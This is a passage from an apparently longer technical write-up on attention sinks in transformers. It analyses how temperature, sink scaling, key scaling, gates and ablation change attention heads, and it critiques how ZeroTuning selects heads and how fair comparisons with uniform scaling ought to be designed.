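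A higher temperature also limits how much a head's output can change when its query changes. *Jeva* considers a head that scores tokens by the plain dot product of query and key, where keys have norm at most 1 and values have norm at most $R$. At temperature $\tau$, a small change in the query then changes the output by at most $R/\tau$ times the size of that change.

All these results assume fixed scores, which is accurate for a change to one head. If the temperature changes throughout a model, later layers receive different vectors and calculate different scores, so entropy in some later heads could even fall.

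### Scaling the weight on the sink

ZeroTuning multiplies the sink's weight $a_0$ by a factor $\gamma$ and then divides the whole row by its new total, $D$:

$$D = \gamma a_0 + (1 - a_0) = (\gamma - 1)a_0 + 1$$

$$a_0' = \frac{\gamma a_0}{D}, \qquad a_i' = \frac{a_i}{D} \quad (i \ge 1)$$

Every content token's weight changes by the same factor, so $D$ cancels from the ratio between any two of them:

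$$\frac{a_i'}{a_j'} = \frac{a_i}{a_j}$$

Any measure of breadth over the content tokens therefore stays exactly the same. The head's output becomes

$$o' = \frac{1}{D}\Big(\gamma a_0 v_0 + \sum_{i \ge 1} a_i v_i\Big)$$

where $v_0$ is the sink's value vector. If that vector is close to zero, the first term disappears and the new output is simply the old one multiplied by $1/D$. The intervention then changes transfer and leaves breadth over the content tokens as it was.

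With $\gamma = 1.5$, $D$ is 1.3 and the head in the film review writes 77% as much as before. With $\gamma = 0.6$, $D$ is 0.76 and the head writes 132% as much. The table compares these settings with changes in temperature. The effective number covers only the two words and uses $\beta$ near 1.

| Setting | BOS | "hardly" | "good" | Ratio of the words | Effective number of words | Entropy of the row (nats) |
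|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3:1 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| γ = 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 3:1 | 1.75 | 0.79 |
| γ = 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 3:1 | 1.75 | 0.99 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 9:1 | 1.38 | 0.59 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.7:1 | 1.93 | 1.04 |

Setting $\gamma$ to 0.6 and doubling the temperature both leave BOS with 0.47 and the two words with the same total, but only doubling the temperature changes the split between them.

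The entropy of the whole row moves under sink scaling even though the breadth over the words doesn't. To find the direction, write $H$ for the entropy over the content tokens, which stays constant, and differentiate the earlier formula that splits the row's entropy between the sink and the rest:

$$\frac{dH_{\text{row}}}{da_0} = \ln\frac{1-a_0}{a_0} - H$$

The derivative is zero when $(1-a_0)/a_0 = e^{H}$, which gives the turning point:

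$$a_0 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{H}}$$

Adding weight to the sink raises the row's entropy when the sink is below this share and lowers it when the sink is above. The turning point falls as $e^H$, the effective number of content tokens, grows. It is 36% for the two words in the review but 2.4% for a head that draws on 40 tokens. Almost any real sink exceeds 2.4%, so in broad heads $\gamma > 1$ will nearly always lower the row's entropy. An engineer who tracked only that entropy would wrongly conclude that attention had narrowed among the content tokens.

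As in the nudge test, the same $\gamma$ has a larger effect on heads with larger sink shares. Cutting a head's transfer by a fifth requires a $\gamma$ of 1.28 if the sink has 90% of the weight and 6 if it has 5%.

Very small values of $\gamma$ are risky for idle heads. At $\gamma = 0$, the weight on the content tokens grows by a factor of $1/(1-a_0)$. The idle head in the "Anna sleeps" example gave BOS 98.7% of its weight, so this factor would be 75, and the head would write (1, 1) instead of (0.11, 0.01). Han and colleagues mark values below 0.3 or above 6.5 as likely to harm a model. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that removing attention to apparently empty sinks disrupted the final representations.

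### How "flattening" can go with lower entropy

Han and colleagues write that $\gamma > 1$ "flattens" attention over the remaining tokens and that $\gamma < 1$ sharpens it. They mean the absolute differences between weights:

$$a_i' - a_j' = \frac{a_i - a_j}{D}$$

In the film review, the gap between the weights on "hardly" and "good" grows from 0.20 to 0.26 at $\gamma = 0.6$ and shrinks to 0.15 at $\gamma = 1.5$. At $\gamma = 1.5$, the gap shrinks because both weights do, but their ratio stays at 75 to 25. The entropy of the row falls from 0.90 to 0.79 because BOS receives more of the weight. Raising $\gamma$ to 1.5 therefore counts as flattening if measured by the absolute difference between the two words, as no change if measured by their ratio, and as sharpening if measured by the entropy of the row.

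The wording suggests an explanation for the accuracy gains that Han and colleagues report. They argue that models give too much importance to isolated negative words in reviews, and that more attention on the first token produces a more balanced reading. The unmodified model labelled the "hardly a masterpiece" review negative, and with $\gamma = 4$ it correctly labelled it positive. Yet in the example head, "hardly" would still have three times the weight of "good", whatever the value of $\gamma$.

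A more balanced reading could still arise across heads. If the heads that pick up "hardly" have stronger sinks than those that pick up "good", the same $\gamma$ reduces their output by a larger fraction. Later layers also receive altered vectors and may really attend more evenly. Checking either would require measuring several heads before and after the change, since neither effect follows from the algebra of one head.

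### When the sink's value isn't close to zero

Multiplying the output by $1/D$ is exact only for a sink whose value vector is zero. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* found that in one first-layer head of Llama 3.1-8B, the first token's value vector was already near zero and clearly shorter than those of punctuation-like tokens. The error is small when the vector is this short. For example, if the sink's value vector has length 0.1 and both words share a value vector of length 2, the approximation at $\gamma = 1.5$ is off by at most 0.02 in an output of about 0.7.

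*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* tested how far this holds by setting the first token's value to zero, either in all heads or only in those that gave that token more than 75% of their attention on average. It then ran nine benchmarks.

| Model | Unchanged | Value set to zero in strong-sink heads | Value set to zero in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.36 | 70.38 | 64.10 |
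| Qwen3-14B | 66.91 | 67.09 | 65.90 |

In heads with strong sinks, the first token's value evidently contributes almost nothing, so the approximation should work well there. Changing all heads lowered Qwen3-8B's average score by six points and its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 75.42 to 50.27, although the paper calls the drop negligible. Some heads with weaker sinks must be using the first token's value. In those heads, a larger $\gamma$ would amplify that value and reduce everything else.

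The effect can reverse for a broadcast sink. Suppose the sink's value vector and the one shared by the two words both have length 2 and are at right angles to each other. The length of the head's output then rises from 1.44 to 1.52 at $\gamma = 1.5$, even though the contribution from the words falls by 23%. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the general limit. By the triangle inequality, an output can't be longer than the sum of each token's weight times the length of its value. Moving weight to a sink lowers this limit only if the sink's value is shorter than the average length of the values it replaces.

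The direction of a short value vector may also matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) studies models that process video, audio and text together, and describes the sink's value as a shared bias that the head adds to every token. Rotating head outputs towards this vector without changing their length raised accuracy on three tests by 0.3 to 0.7 points. These small gains show that an intervention can have an effect without changing a head's breadth or the length of its output.

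### Scaling keys and queries

Fast implementations of attention don't give access to the weights, so Han and colleagues scale the sink's key vector instead. Multiplying the key by $c$ multiplies the sink's score $z_0$ by $c$. The new weights are the same as those from sink scaling with

$$\gamma = e^{(c-1)z_0}$$

The ratios among the content tokens again stay fixed, but the strength of the change now depends exponentially on the sink's score, which varies across heads and queries. With $c = 1.5$ and a starting share of 0.60, the sink's share rises to 0.80 if its score is 2 and to 0.95 if its score is 5, but falls to 0.48 if its score is −1. A sink with a negative score can still hold most of the weight if the other tokens score even lower. In Llama-3-8B the sink's share should usually rise, because Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most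 queries. Han and colleagues report that moderate key scaling followed the same trends as direct scaling, but that accuracy dropped sharply at extreme settings.

Key scaling is also harder to confine to one head. In models such as Llama 3.1, several heads share each key vector, so scaling a stored key affects every head that uses it.

Scaling the query and scaling the key have different effects, although Han and colleagues treat them as equivalent. Multiplying a query by $c$ multiplies every score in its row by $c$, which is the same as dividing the temperature by $c$. With $c = 2$, the ratio between "hardly" and "good" would become 9:1.

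An exact alternative needs neither. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* calculates the sink's weight, $a_0$, from the sink's score and a total that the fast implementation already returns. Adding $(\gamma - 1)a_0v_0$ to the finished output and dividing by $D$ then gives the same result as scaling the weight directly.

Yoo and colleagues instead set the key's largest component to zero. This nearly eliminated the attention sinks and lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 61.3% on one video test. In a second model, accuracy on another test fell from 51.7% to 37.8%. They interpret this as evidence that the sink's key carries meaningful information. Based on the algebra, accuracy may also have fallen because every head that had written little writes a great deal without a sink.

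### Gates and ablation

A gate multiplies a head's finished output by a number $m$. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Scaled Attention* that this does not alter the attention weights. Breadth and the sink's share therefore stay the same, and only transfer changes. Some models learn gates in training, but an engineer can also add a gate with a constant $m$ to a finished model.

An empty sink works like a gate, just as an artificial sink does. The multiplier is the content tokens' total weight, $1 - a_0$, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* shows that it has the same form as a learned gate:

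$$1 - a_0 = \sigma(L - z_0), \qquad L = \ln\sum_{i\ge1}e^{z_i}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The gate opens when the content tokens' combined score $L$ is high compared with the sink's score $z_0$. Multiplying the sink's weight by $\gamma$ adds $\ln\gamma$ to $z_0$, which raises the threshold for opening. For the artificial sink described earlier, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* derives a gate of the same form, with a learned constant in place of $z_0$.

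Sink scaling and a constant gate therefore affect different positions in a text. The next table shows their effects at three positions for one head with an empty sink. The effects are the same at the middle position.

| Position | Sink's share | Content weight before | Content weight with γ = 1.5 | Content weight times a gate of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly idle | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
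| Partly active | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Fully active | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Sink scaling reduces what a head transfers by the largest proportion when the head is nearly idle and has little to transfer. It hardly affects the head at its most active, so a moderate $\gamma$ won't correct a head that transfers too much only when fully active, but a gate will.

Bae and colleagues propose a change that affects both quantities. They multiply the softmax weights by a number that depends on the input and then add the same small amount to every token's weight. For example, multiplying the weights in the film review by 0.8 and adding 0.067 to each gives 0.55, 0.31 and 0.15. The row still sums to one, apart from rounding, but the ratio between "hardly" and "good" falls from 3:1 to 2.1:1.

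Zero ablation is a gate with $m = 0$. A very large $\gamma$ has nearly the same effect but leaves the sink's value in the output, so the two match only if that value is zero. Mean ablation uses a constant vector, which may have a large norm but contains no information about the current text.

Ablating heads with similarly large sink shares can have opposite effects. Yoo and colleagues removed heads one at a time and tested for hallucinated sights and sounds. Removing a head that gave the sink 76% of its attention improved the overall result by 1.4%, while removing another that gave it 78% worsened the result by 3.9%.

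### Effects side by side

Two of the operations above can together narrow a head while holding its sink's share constant, which none of them can do alone. In the film review, halving the temperature gives weights of 0.78 on BOS, 0.20 on "hardly" and 0.02 on "good". Applying $\gamma = 0.42$ then returns BOS to 0.60 and leaves 0.36 on "hardly" and 0.04 on "good", a ratio of 9:1. The two words have the same total weight as at the start. The length of the output may still change because the head now mixes their value vectors in different proportions, but a gate can correct the length.

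The table covers only the changed head and assumes an empty sink. "Transfer" means the combined contribution of the content tokens, ignoring any cancellation between their values.

| Intervention | Breadth over content tokens | Transfer | Sink's share | Entropy of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Rises unless already even | Rises if the sink scores above the weighted average | Falls if the sink scores above the weighted average | Rises |
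| Lower temperature | Falls unless already even | Falls if the sink scores above the weighted average | Rises if the sink scores above the weighted average | Falls |
| Sink weight times γ > 1 | Unchanged | Falls by a factor of D | Rises | Falls if the share is above 1/(1 + exp(H)) |
| Sink weight times γ < 1 | Unchanged | Rises by a factor of 1/D | Falls | Rises while the share is above 1/(1 + exp(H)) |
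| Longer sink key | Unchanged | Falls if the sink's score is positive | Rises if the sink's score is positive | Depends on the share, as for γ |
| Gate below 1 | Unchanged | Falls by the chosen factor | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zero ablation | Unchanged, but without effect | None | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mean ablation | Unchanged, but without effect | A constant vector for every text | Unchanged | Unchanged |

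## The argument for changing only some heads, and what a fair test requires

An engineer who finds that some heads respond well to a change and others badly will naturally want to change only the ones that respond well. The case for expecting this to beat the same change in every head rests on five premises:

1. Heads need different amounts of mixing.
2. The sorting method finds the heads that depart from what they need.
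3. The intervention corrects that departure.
4. Corrections to separate heads add up.
5. The gain exceeds what extra freedom in the search would buy anyway.

A selective intervention can raise accuracy even if one of these is false, but the gain then has a different explanation.

### Do heads need different corrections?

Heads do different jobs and need different breadths of attention. The main objection to changing only some heads is that training has already adjusted each one to its job. If every head has a different but correct breadth, none needs correcting. If all are too broad or all are too narrow, a uniform change is enough.

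Training minimised the average loss over a vast range of text, but a single task may call for something else, so a finished model could benefit from a correction. This doesn't explain why the correction should differ between heads. Han and colleagues provide more direct evidence for that. They found that, on the same task, the same increase in first-token attention raised accuracy when applied to some heads and lowered it when applied to others. How much this supports the case for treating heads differently depends on how many of those differences are real.

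### Does the sorting find the right heads?

Llama-3.1-8B, the model in that experiment, has 1,024 heads. Suppose that none of them matters to the task, but that nudging any one of them flips 10 of 500 answers, with each flip equally likely to correct an answer or spoil it. The net change then has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2 answers, which is about 0.6 percentage points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula:

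$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{q - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of questions that change between right and wrong, $\Delta$ is the true change in accuracy and $n$ is the number of questions. Only the changed answers add noise. In the example, $q$ is 0.02 and $\Delta$ is zero. The binomial distribution gives the number of heads to expect at each result:

| Apparent change in accuracy (points) | Expected number of heads |
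|---|---|
| +1.2 or more | 56 |
| +0.8 | 120 |
| +0.4 | 210 |
| 0 | 252 |
| −0.4 | 210 |
| −0.8 | 120 |
| −1.2 or less | 56 |

So 386 inert heads look helpful and another 386 look harmful. If the engineer repeated the test on 500 new questions, about 146 of the "helpful" heads would look helpful again. Han and colleagues' rule counts unchanged heads as down-effective, so it would label 386 heads up-effective and 638 down-effective. ZeroTuning then rescales only the larger class, and in this example noise and ties alone would determine which class is larger.

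A finer measure than accuracy can reduce the noise. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and measured the log-probability of the right answer on a word-copying task, which captures changes in confidence that don't flip an answer. The ranking of heads on 100 examples correlated at 0.974 with the ranking on another 100. Removing a head is a much bigger change than nudging it, so a nudge test may be far less stable. Splitting the calibration set in two would show how stable it is.

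A ranking can be stable and still place the wrong heads at the top. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of a model that handles images and text by their attention to a relevant part of the image. Rankings from two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. When they measured attention from different text tokens, the median overlap fell to 49.

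In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) found a similar problem in three audio models that had to describe one of six speakers. Das ranked each model's heads once by the amount of attention on the requested speaker and once by that speaker's share of the head's attention to all six. The two top-100 lists had 69, 37 and 4 heads in common across the three models.

These rankings disagree because they measure different things, so defending any one of them requires an intervention on new data. Huang's ranking passed such a test. The five heads that mattered most in the first half of the data had an average effect of 0.412 nats in the second half, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. This shows that the model used those heads for copying, but not that any of them mixed too much or too little.

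### Does the change correct the fault?

A head that is important to the model's answers isn't necessarily a good place to intervene. Kadir and Sonntag tested twelve sets of 100 heads in two ways. When they blocked the heads' attention to the image, the probability of the right answer fell far more for two of the sets than for any of 250 random sets from the same layers. When they forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image, none of the twelve sets steered the answers better than random sets did. The forced change was extreme, so a milder one might have revealed a difference between the chosen and random sets.

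The intervention may also have effects the engineer did not intend. Das steered an audio model by raising the attention scores of one speaker's segment in 100 heads and lowering those of the other five speakers' segments. At the strength where the effect levelled off, only 17% of the attention the chosen segment gained came from the other speakers. About 42% came from the text of the prompt and 41% from the attention sink, so the change must also have made some heads draw more on content. At a lower strength, 82% came from the other speakers.

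Code meant to change one head can change something else. Huang audited an existing program that was meant to silence one head but instead zeroed part of the layer's output after the output matrix had combined all the heads. Its results correlated at only 0.057 with those of a correct version, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

An engineer can guard against all of this by measuring the head's breadth over content tokens, its sink share and the length of its output before and after the change, and checking that only the intended quantity differs.

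### Do corrections to separate heads add up?

Sorting tests change one head at a time, but a selective intervention changes hundreds together. For small changes $\delta_h$, the effect on a smooth measure such as log-probability is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_h g_h\,\delta_h + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h,k} c_{hk}\,\delta_h\delta_k$$

where $g_h$ is the effect of head $h$ on its own and $c_{hk}$ measures how the effect of one head depends on another. The corrections add up only if the terms for pairs of different heads are negligible. With 1,024 heads there are 523,776 pairs, so even weak interactions could matter. One source of interactions is the compensation by later parts of the model that Kadem and Zheng point out.

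This compensation is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed it in *The Hydra Effect* when they removed whole attention layers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair on one GPT-2 task to two heads that normally lower the score of the answer that earlier heads promote. When those earlier heads are missing, the two heads lower it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads. They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token (the model's score for that token before the final softmax). Self-repair is the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

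$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, over a million tokens. In this and other models, the remaining components partly made up for the loss of many heads, especially those in later layers. How much they made up varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head's normal output.

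Some of the repair happened without any change in other heads. Removing a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what remains. By a rough estimate, this made up for 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into its sources. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", and measured how far the model preferred "Mary" to "John". If $D$ is the contribution lost from the damaged heads, the loss at the output is

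$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $R$ comes from suppressing heads that push down less, $B$ from all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ from the final normalisation. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which $R$ supplied 0.32 and $B$ supplied 0.51. When the removed contribution was 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M made up all of it and slightly more, while Pythia-12B made up only about 0.12. Self-repair may therefore distort single-head tests less in larger models, at least on this task.

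This can also happen when heads remain active. When Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, the heads contributed 1.70 logits less, but the output fell by only 0.54.

Later layers compensate for small changes too. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal from a few important neurons in four models and measured the response of 81 units in later layers. The response was nearly linear in 68 of them, and most of these 68 opposed the change. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where many layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. When they scaled up the previous layer's contribution, the reversal grew almost in proportion.

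Corrections can still add up when the rest of the model compensates proportionally. If it always cancels 60% of each correction, it also cancels 60% of their sum. A single-head test already includes that loss because it measures the final answer. Additivity fails when the compensation runs out or when the response to one change depends on another. In Pythia-410M, the suppressing heads had almost nothing left to release once ten heads were gone, so the model would compensate less for damage to an eleventh than for damage to the first. Ahmad and colleagues also found that weakly disturbing two neurons together moved the later units by more than the sum of the separate effects.

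Accuracy can't rise by more than 100 percentage points, yet the apparent gains of the 386 "helpful" heads in the noise example total 252. An engineer therefore has to test the chosen heads together rather than adding up their separate gains. Han and colleagues did this, and treating both of their classes of heads worked no better than treating one.

### Would a wider search have gained as much?

Suppose an engineer may choose a separate strength $\gamma_h$ for each of $H$ heads. One of the available choices is to give all heads the same strength. If $\hat A$ is accuracy on the calibration set, then

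$$\max_{\gamma_1,\ldots,\gamma_H} \hat A(\gamma_1,\ldots,\gamma_H) \;\ge\; \max_{\gamma} \hat A(\gamma,\ldots,\gamma)$$

A per-head search can't do worse than a uniform search on the calibration set if it tries the best uniform setting. This is true even if the heads don't differ, so the two searches can only be compared fairly on held-out data.

A selective intervention with a fixed number of heads and one shared strength, however, can lose to uniform scaling even on the calibration set. This is because if it changes 300 heads and leaves 724 alone, no strength makes it uniform except $\gamma = 1$, which changes nothing. A win on that set is still weak evidence if the engineer used the same questions to choose the 300 heads.

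The best score in a search is also too high on average, because a setting can come out best partly by luck. This is called the winner's curse. Hu and Tang show that if $K$ settings are equally good and have independent errors, the expected score of the best one is too high by $\kappa_K$ standard deviations, where $\kappa_{16}$ is 1.77. If each setting changes 50 of 500 answers, the standard deviation is 1.4 points, so the best of 16 useless settings will appear to gain 2.5 points on average. Neighbouring strengths in a uniform search change many of the same answers, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. A per-head search can try far more varied settings, so its bias can be larger.

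In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. The final score on the questions used for selection was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy when there were 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. Head searches may overstate their gains by a different amount, but they also keep whatever scores best.

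Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend evaluating the whole tuning procedure instead of only the best-scoring setting. For head selection, that would mean repeating the sorting and the search on several calibration sets and averaging the results on fresh questions. Uniform and selective tuning should get the same budget each time. A fair comparison may need several budgets, since a search over many heads could require more data before it helps.

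### The comparisons a decisive test needs

Each of the following arms tests a different explanation for a gain from selected heads.

| Comparison arm | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| All heads at their best shared strength | Selection adds nothing |
| Random subsets of the same size, from the same layers | Any heads at that depth would do |
| The opposite subset, at the same strength and at its own best strength | The sorting doesn't separate heads that need different changes |
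| A subset of the same size ranked by breadth | A cheap measurement finds equally good heads |
| Other arms with the same search effort | The selective method simply had more attempts |
| All heads with the same total change | A gentler change would have done as well |

One random subset of heads isn't enough for a fair test, because results can vary widely between subsets. Das drew five sets of 29 heads from the same layers of an audio model built on Llama-3.1-8B, and their steering accuracy ranged from 0.008 to 0.650. In another model, the accuracy of five sets of 34 heads ranged only from 0.133 to 0.158. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar problem with random ablations in Pythia 1B, where the original draw gave 36.05% and eight new draws ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%.

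With $R$ random sets, of which $b$ do at least as well as the selected set, Kadir and Sonntag calculate

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

Comparison with a single random set of heads can't give a p-value below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets. Huang used 1,000 sets but saved computation by averaging effects already measured for single heads. That is enough to test the ranking, but testing a joint intervention requires changing all the heads in each random set at once.

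The opposite subset should be matched in size, because the two classes may differ in size. In the noise example, the engineer should draw 386 of the 638 down-effective heads. Han and colleagues compare all heads, each class, and both classes together, but do not include a random or breadth-ranked subset.

Search effort is harder to match. Sorting 1,024 heads takes 1,024 passes through the calibration set, whereas a uniform search soon runs out of useful strengths to try. A stricter comparison would use those passes to try about 1,000 random subsets, then test the best one on new questions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares several selection rules using equal numbers of heads, but acknowledges that it didn't match their total computation.

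To match the total change, the engineer can add up how far each head's output vector moves. Suppose all 1,024 heads have outputs of equal length and an empty sink with 60% of the weight. Setting $\gamma$ to 1.5 in 256 of them shortens each of those outputs by 23%. Spreading the same total change over all the heads shortens each output by 5.8%, which requires a $\gamma$ of 1.10. The engineer should test the uniform arm at this strength as well as at the strength that works best for it.

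A further control is to test a change of the same size that is unrelated to what the component computes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for whole blocks of an image model, matching the position of the change as well. For a head, the equivalent would be to add a random vector to its output, with the same norm as the change the correction makes. If that helped as much, the benefit would not come from correcting the mixing.

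A selective intervention also needs separate sets of questions for sorting the heads, choosing its strength and running the final test. *ObserverBench* (2026), for example, ranked 784 heads by attention, tested the top 32 on a separate set of prompts and chose eight. It then compared these eight with matched heads on another 256 prompts.

The final test should be large, because two good methods will agree on most answers. If exactly one of them is right on 5% of questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point with 500 questions and 0.5 points with 2,000. A one-point advantage would be hard to distinguish from chance with only 500 questions.

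## Scaling attention to the first token in selected heads and in all heads

ZeroTuning gives an unusually direct comparison between changing selected heads and changing all heads, because it makes the same kind of change in both cases. Han and colleagues multiplied the attention on the first token by a factor γ and searched for the best γ, once for all heads and once for a chosen subset. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on seven classification datasets rose from 59.7% to 64.6% with all heads and to 71.4% with selected heads. On seven multiple-choice datasets, it rose from 58.8% to 60.5% with all heads and to 61.5% with selected heads.

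### How ZeroTuning selects heads

ZeroTuning doesn't retrain the model. It needs a calibration set, for which Han and colleagues drew 500 random questions per experiment, and it has three steps:

1. Sort the heads into up-effective and down-effective ones by multiplying the first token's attention by 1.5 in one head at a time.
2. Keep the class with more heads and leave the other class alone.
3. Apply one γ to the heads in the larger class, and search for the value that gives the highest accuracy on the calibration set.

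By default, ZeroTuning changes only the top 40% of heads. On the film reviews of SST-2, where up-effective heads outnumber down-effective ones, it increases the up-effective heads' attention to the first token. On the exam questions of MMLU, it reduces the down-effective heads' attention to that token.

The second step counts heads and ignores how much each one affects accuracy, so a class of 600 heads with tiny effects would be selected over a class of 424 with large ones. Idle heads also affect the result because they count as down-effective. Excluding every head with a strong sink wouldn't fully solve this, since *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* reports that a score based on first-token attention misses more than 7% of inactive heads on average. In their conference slides, Han and colleagues use a better definition, which classifies heads by which direction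 of scaling helps. However, it requires testing every head a second time, with γ below 1, and they describe only the test at 1.5.

It is also unclear what Han and colleagues tested as "one head". Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, but the plots of single-head results show only 32 numbered heads. They report that choosing the heads and γ takes 4–5 minutes on one GPU. Testing all 1,024 heads on 500 questions in that time would take at least 1,700 runs per second, which is implausibly fast for a model with 8 billion parameters. Testing 32 units would take 16,000 runs, or roughly 60 per second. They may have used far fewer questions for this step, or each number may stand for the heads in that position in all 32 layers. In the second case, ZeroTuning would be sorting groups of unrelated heads, because head 5 in one layer has no special connection with head 5 in the next.

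On MMLU, all 32 results lie within a range of about 2.5 percentage points. If scaling a head flipped nine of 500 answers at random, the results for 32 heads would typically spread about that widely. The SST-2 results span a much wider range, so at least some of those differences are probably real.

### All heads, one class or both

Han and colleagues first scaled attention in all heads together, testing the first, second, third, middle and last token of the text. Scaling attention to the first token gave the largest and steadiest gains. Whether it was better to scale up or down depended on the task. Results on SST-2 improved with γ above 1, while results on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and LogiQA (logic problems) improved with γ below 1.

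On six datasets, scaling only the early or only the middle layers usually helped more than scaling only the late ones, but scaling all layers usually worked best. Selecting layers by depth therefore brought no clear benefit, and the case for selective scaling depends on differences between heads.

To test those differences, Han and colleagues compared four options on SST-2 and MMLU: scaling all heads, only the up-effective heads, only the down-effective heads, or both classes at different strengths. For the last option, they fixed the up-effective heads at their best γ and then tuned the down-effective ones. Scaling one class worked better than scaling all heads, and scaling both classes worked no better than scaling one. When only one class was scaled, the best γ was above 1 for up-effective heads and below 1 for down-effective heads.

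That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two classes have opposite faults. If up-effective heads need more attention on the first token and down-effective heads need less, giving each class its own correction should work best. Han and colleagues suggest that the concatenation of head outputs or poorly matched strengths may be responsible. Concatenation is an unlikely cause, because the output matrix that follows it adds up the heads' contributions. Interactions in later layers are more plausible. Many down-effective heads may also have had no fault to correct.

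Han and colleagues scaled 20%, 40%, 70% or 100% of the heads on SST-2 and MMLU and found that 40–70% worked best. However, the SST-2 test stopped at γ = 2. In a separate comparison, uniform scaling reached 86.2% on SST-2 at γ = 2 and 89.6% at the best γ, so if "100%" means every head in the model, scaling all heads would probably have done better at a different γ. Scaling only some heads also requires tuning the share of heads, which uniform scaling doesn't.

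### Where the gain comes from

The fullest comparison covers 14 datasets, all with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The next table adds the number of test questions, inferred from the scores. Most scores are multiples of 0.2, which implies 500 questions, but the scores fit 56 questions for CB, 253 for AQUA and 299 for ARC-C. The standard errors are rough because they treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions.

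| Dataset | Questions | Untouched | All heads | Selected heads | Selected minus all | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 500 | 73.20 | 89.60 | 91.60 | +2.0 | 1.8 |
| SST-5 | 500 | 45.40 | 49.00 | 52.00 | +3.0 | 3.2 |
| MR | 500 | 89.20 | 91.40 | 92.00 | +0.6 | 1.7 |
| BoolQ | 500 | 69.60 | 71.20 | 82.40 | +11.2 | 2.6 |
| CB | 56 | 82.14 | 83.93 | 89.29 | +5.4 | 6.4 |
| TREC | 500 | 14.00 | 21.80 | 26.20 | +4.4 | 2.7 |
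| SUBJ | 500 | 44.60 | 45.20 | 66.60 | +21.4 | 3.1 |
| Classification average | | 59.73 | 64.59 | 71.44 | +6.9 | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 500 | 67.40 | 68.00 | 68.80 | +0.8 | 2.9 |
| AQUA | 253 | 25.69 | 30.04 | 30.43 | +0.4 | 4.1 |
| MathQA | 500 | 33.60 | 35.00 | 36.60 | +1.6 | 3.0 |
| LogiQA | 500 | 39.40 | 42.80 | 42.80 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| CQA | 500 | 77.60 | 79.20 | 80.40 | +1.2 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 500 | 83.60 | 83.80 | 85.40 | +1.6 | 2.3 |
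| ARC-C | 299 | 84.62 | 84.62 | 85.95 | +1.3 | 2.9 |
| Multiple-choice average | | 58.84 | 60.49 | 61.48 | +1.0 | 1.1 |

Two classification datasets, BoolQ and SUBJ (classifying sentences as subjective or objective), account for 68% of the improvement from scaling selected heads instead of all heads. On the other five classification datasets, selecting heads adds an average of 3.1 points. On SST-2, scaling all heads uniformly provides 16.4 of the 18.4 points that ZeroTuning gains over the unmodified model. In multiple choice, uniform scaling provides 1.65 of the 2.64 points. Selecting heads adds nothing on LogiQA and one correct answer on AQUA.

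(The 19.9% relative improvement in classification that Han and colleagues give in their abstract is slightly too high. It depends on an average of 59.59 for the untouched model, but the seven scores average 59.73, which makes the improvement 19.6%.)

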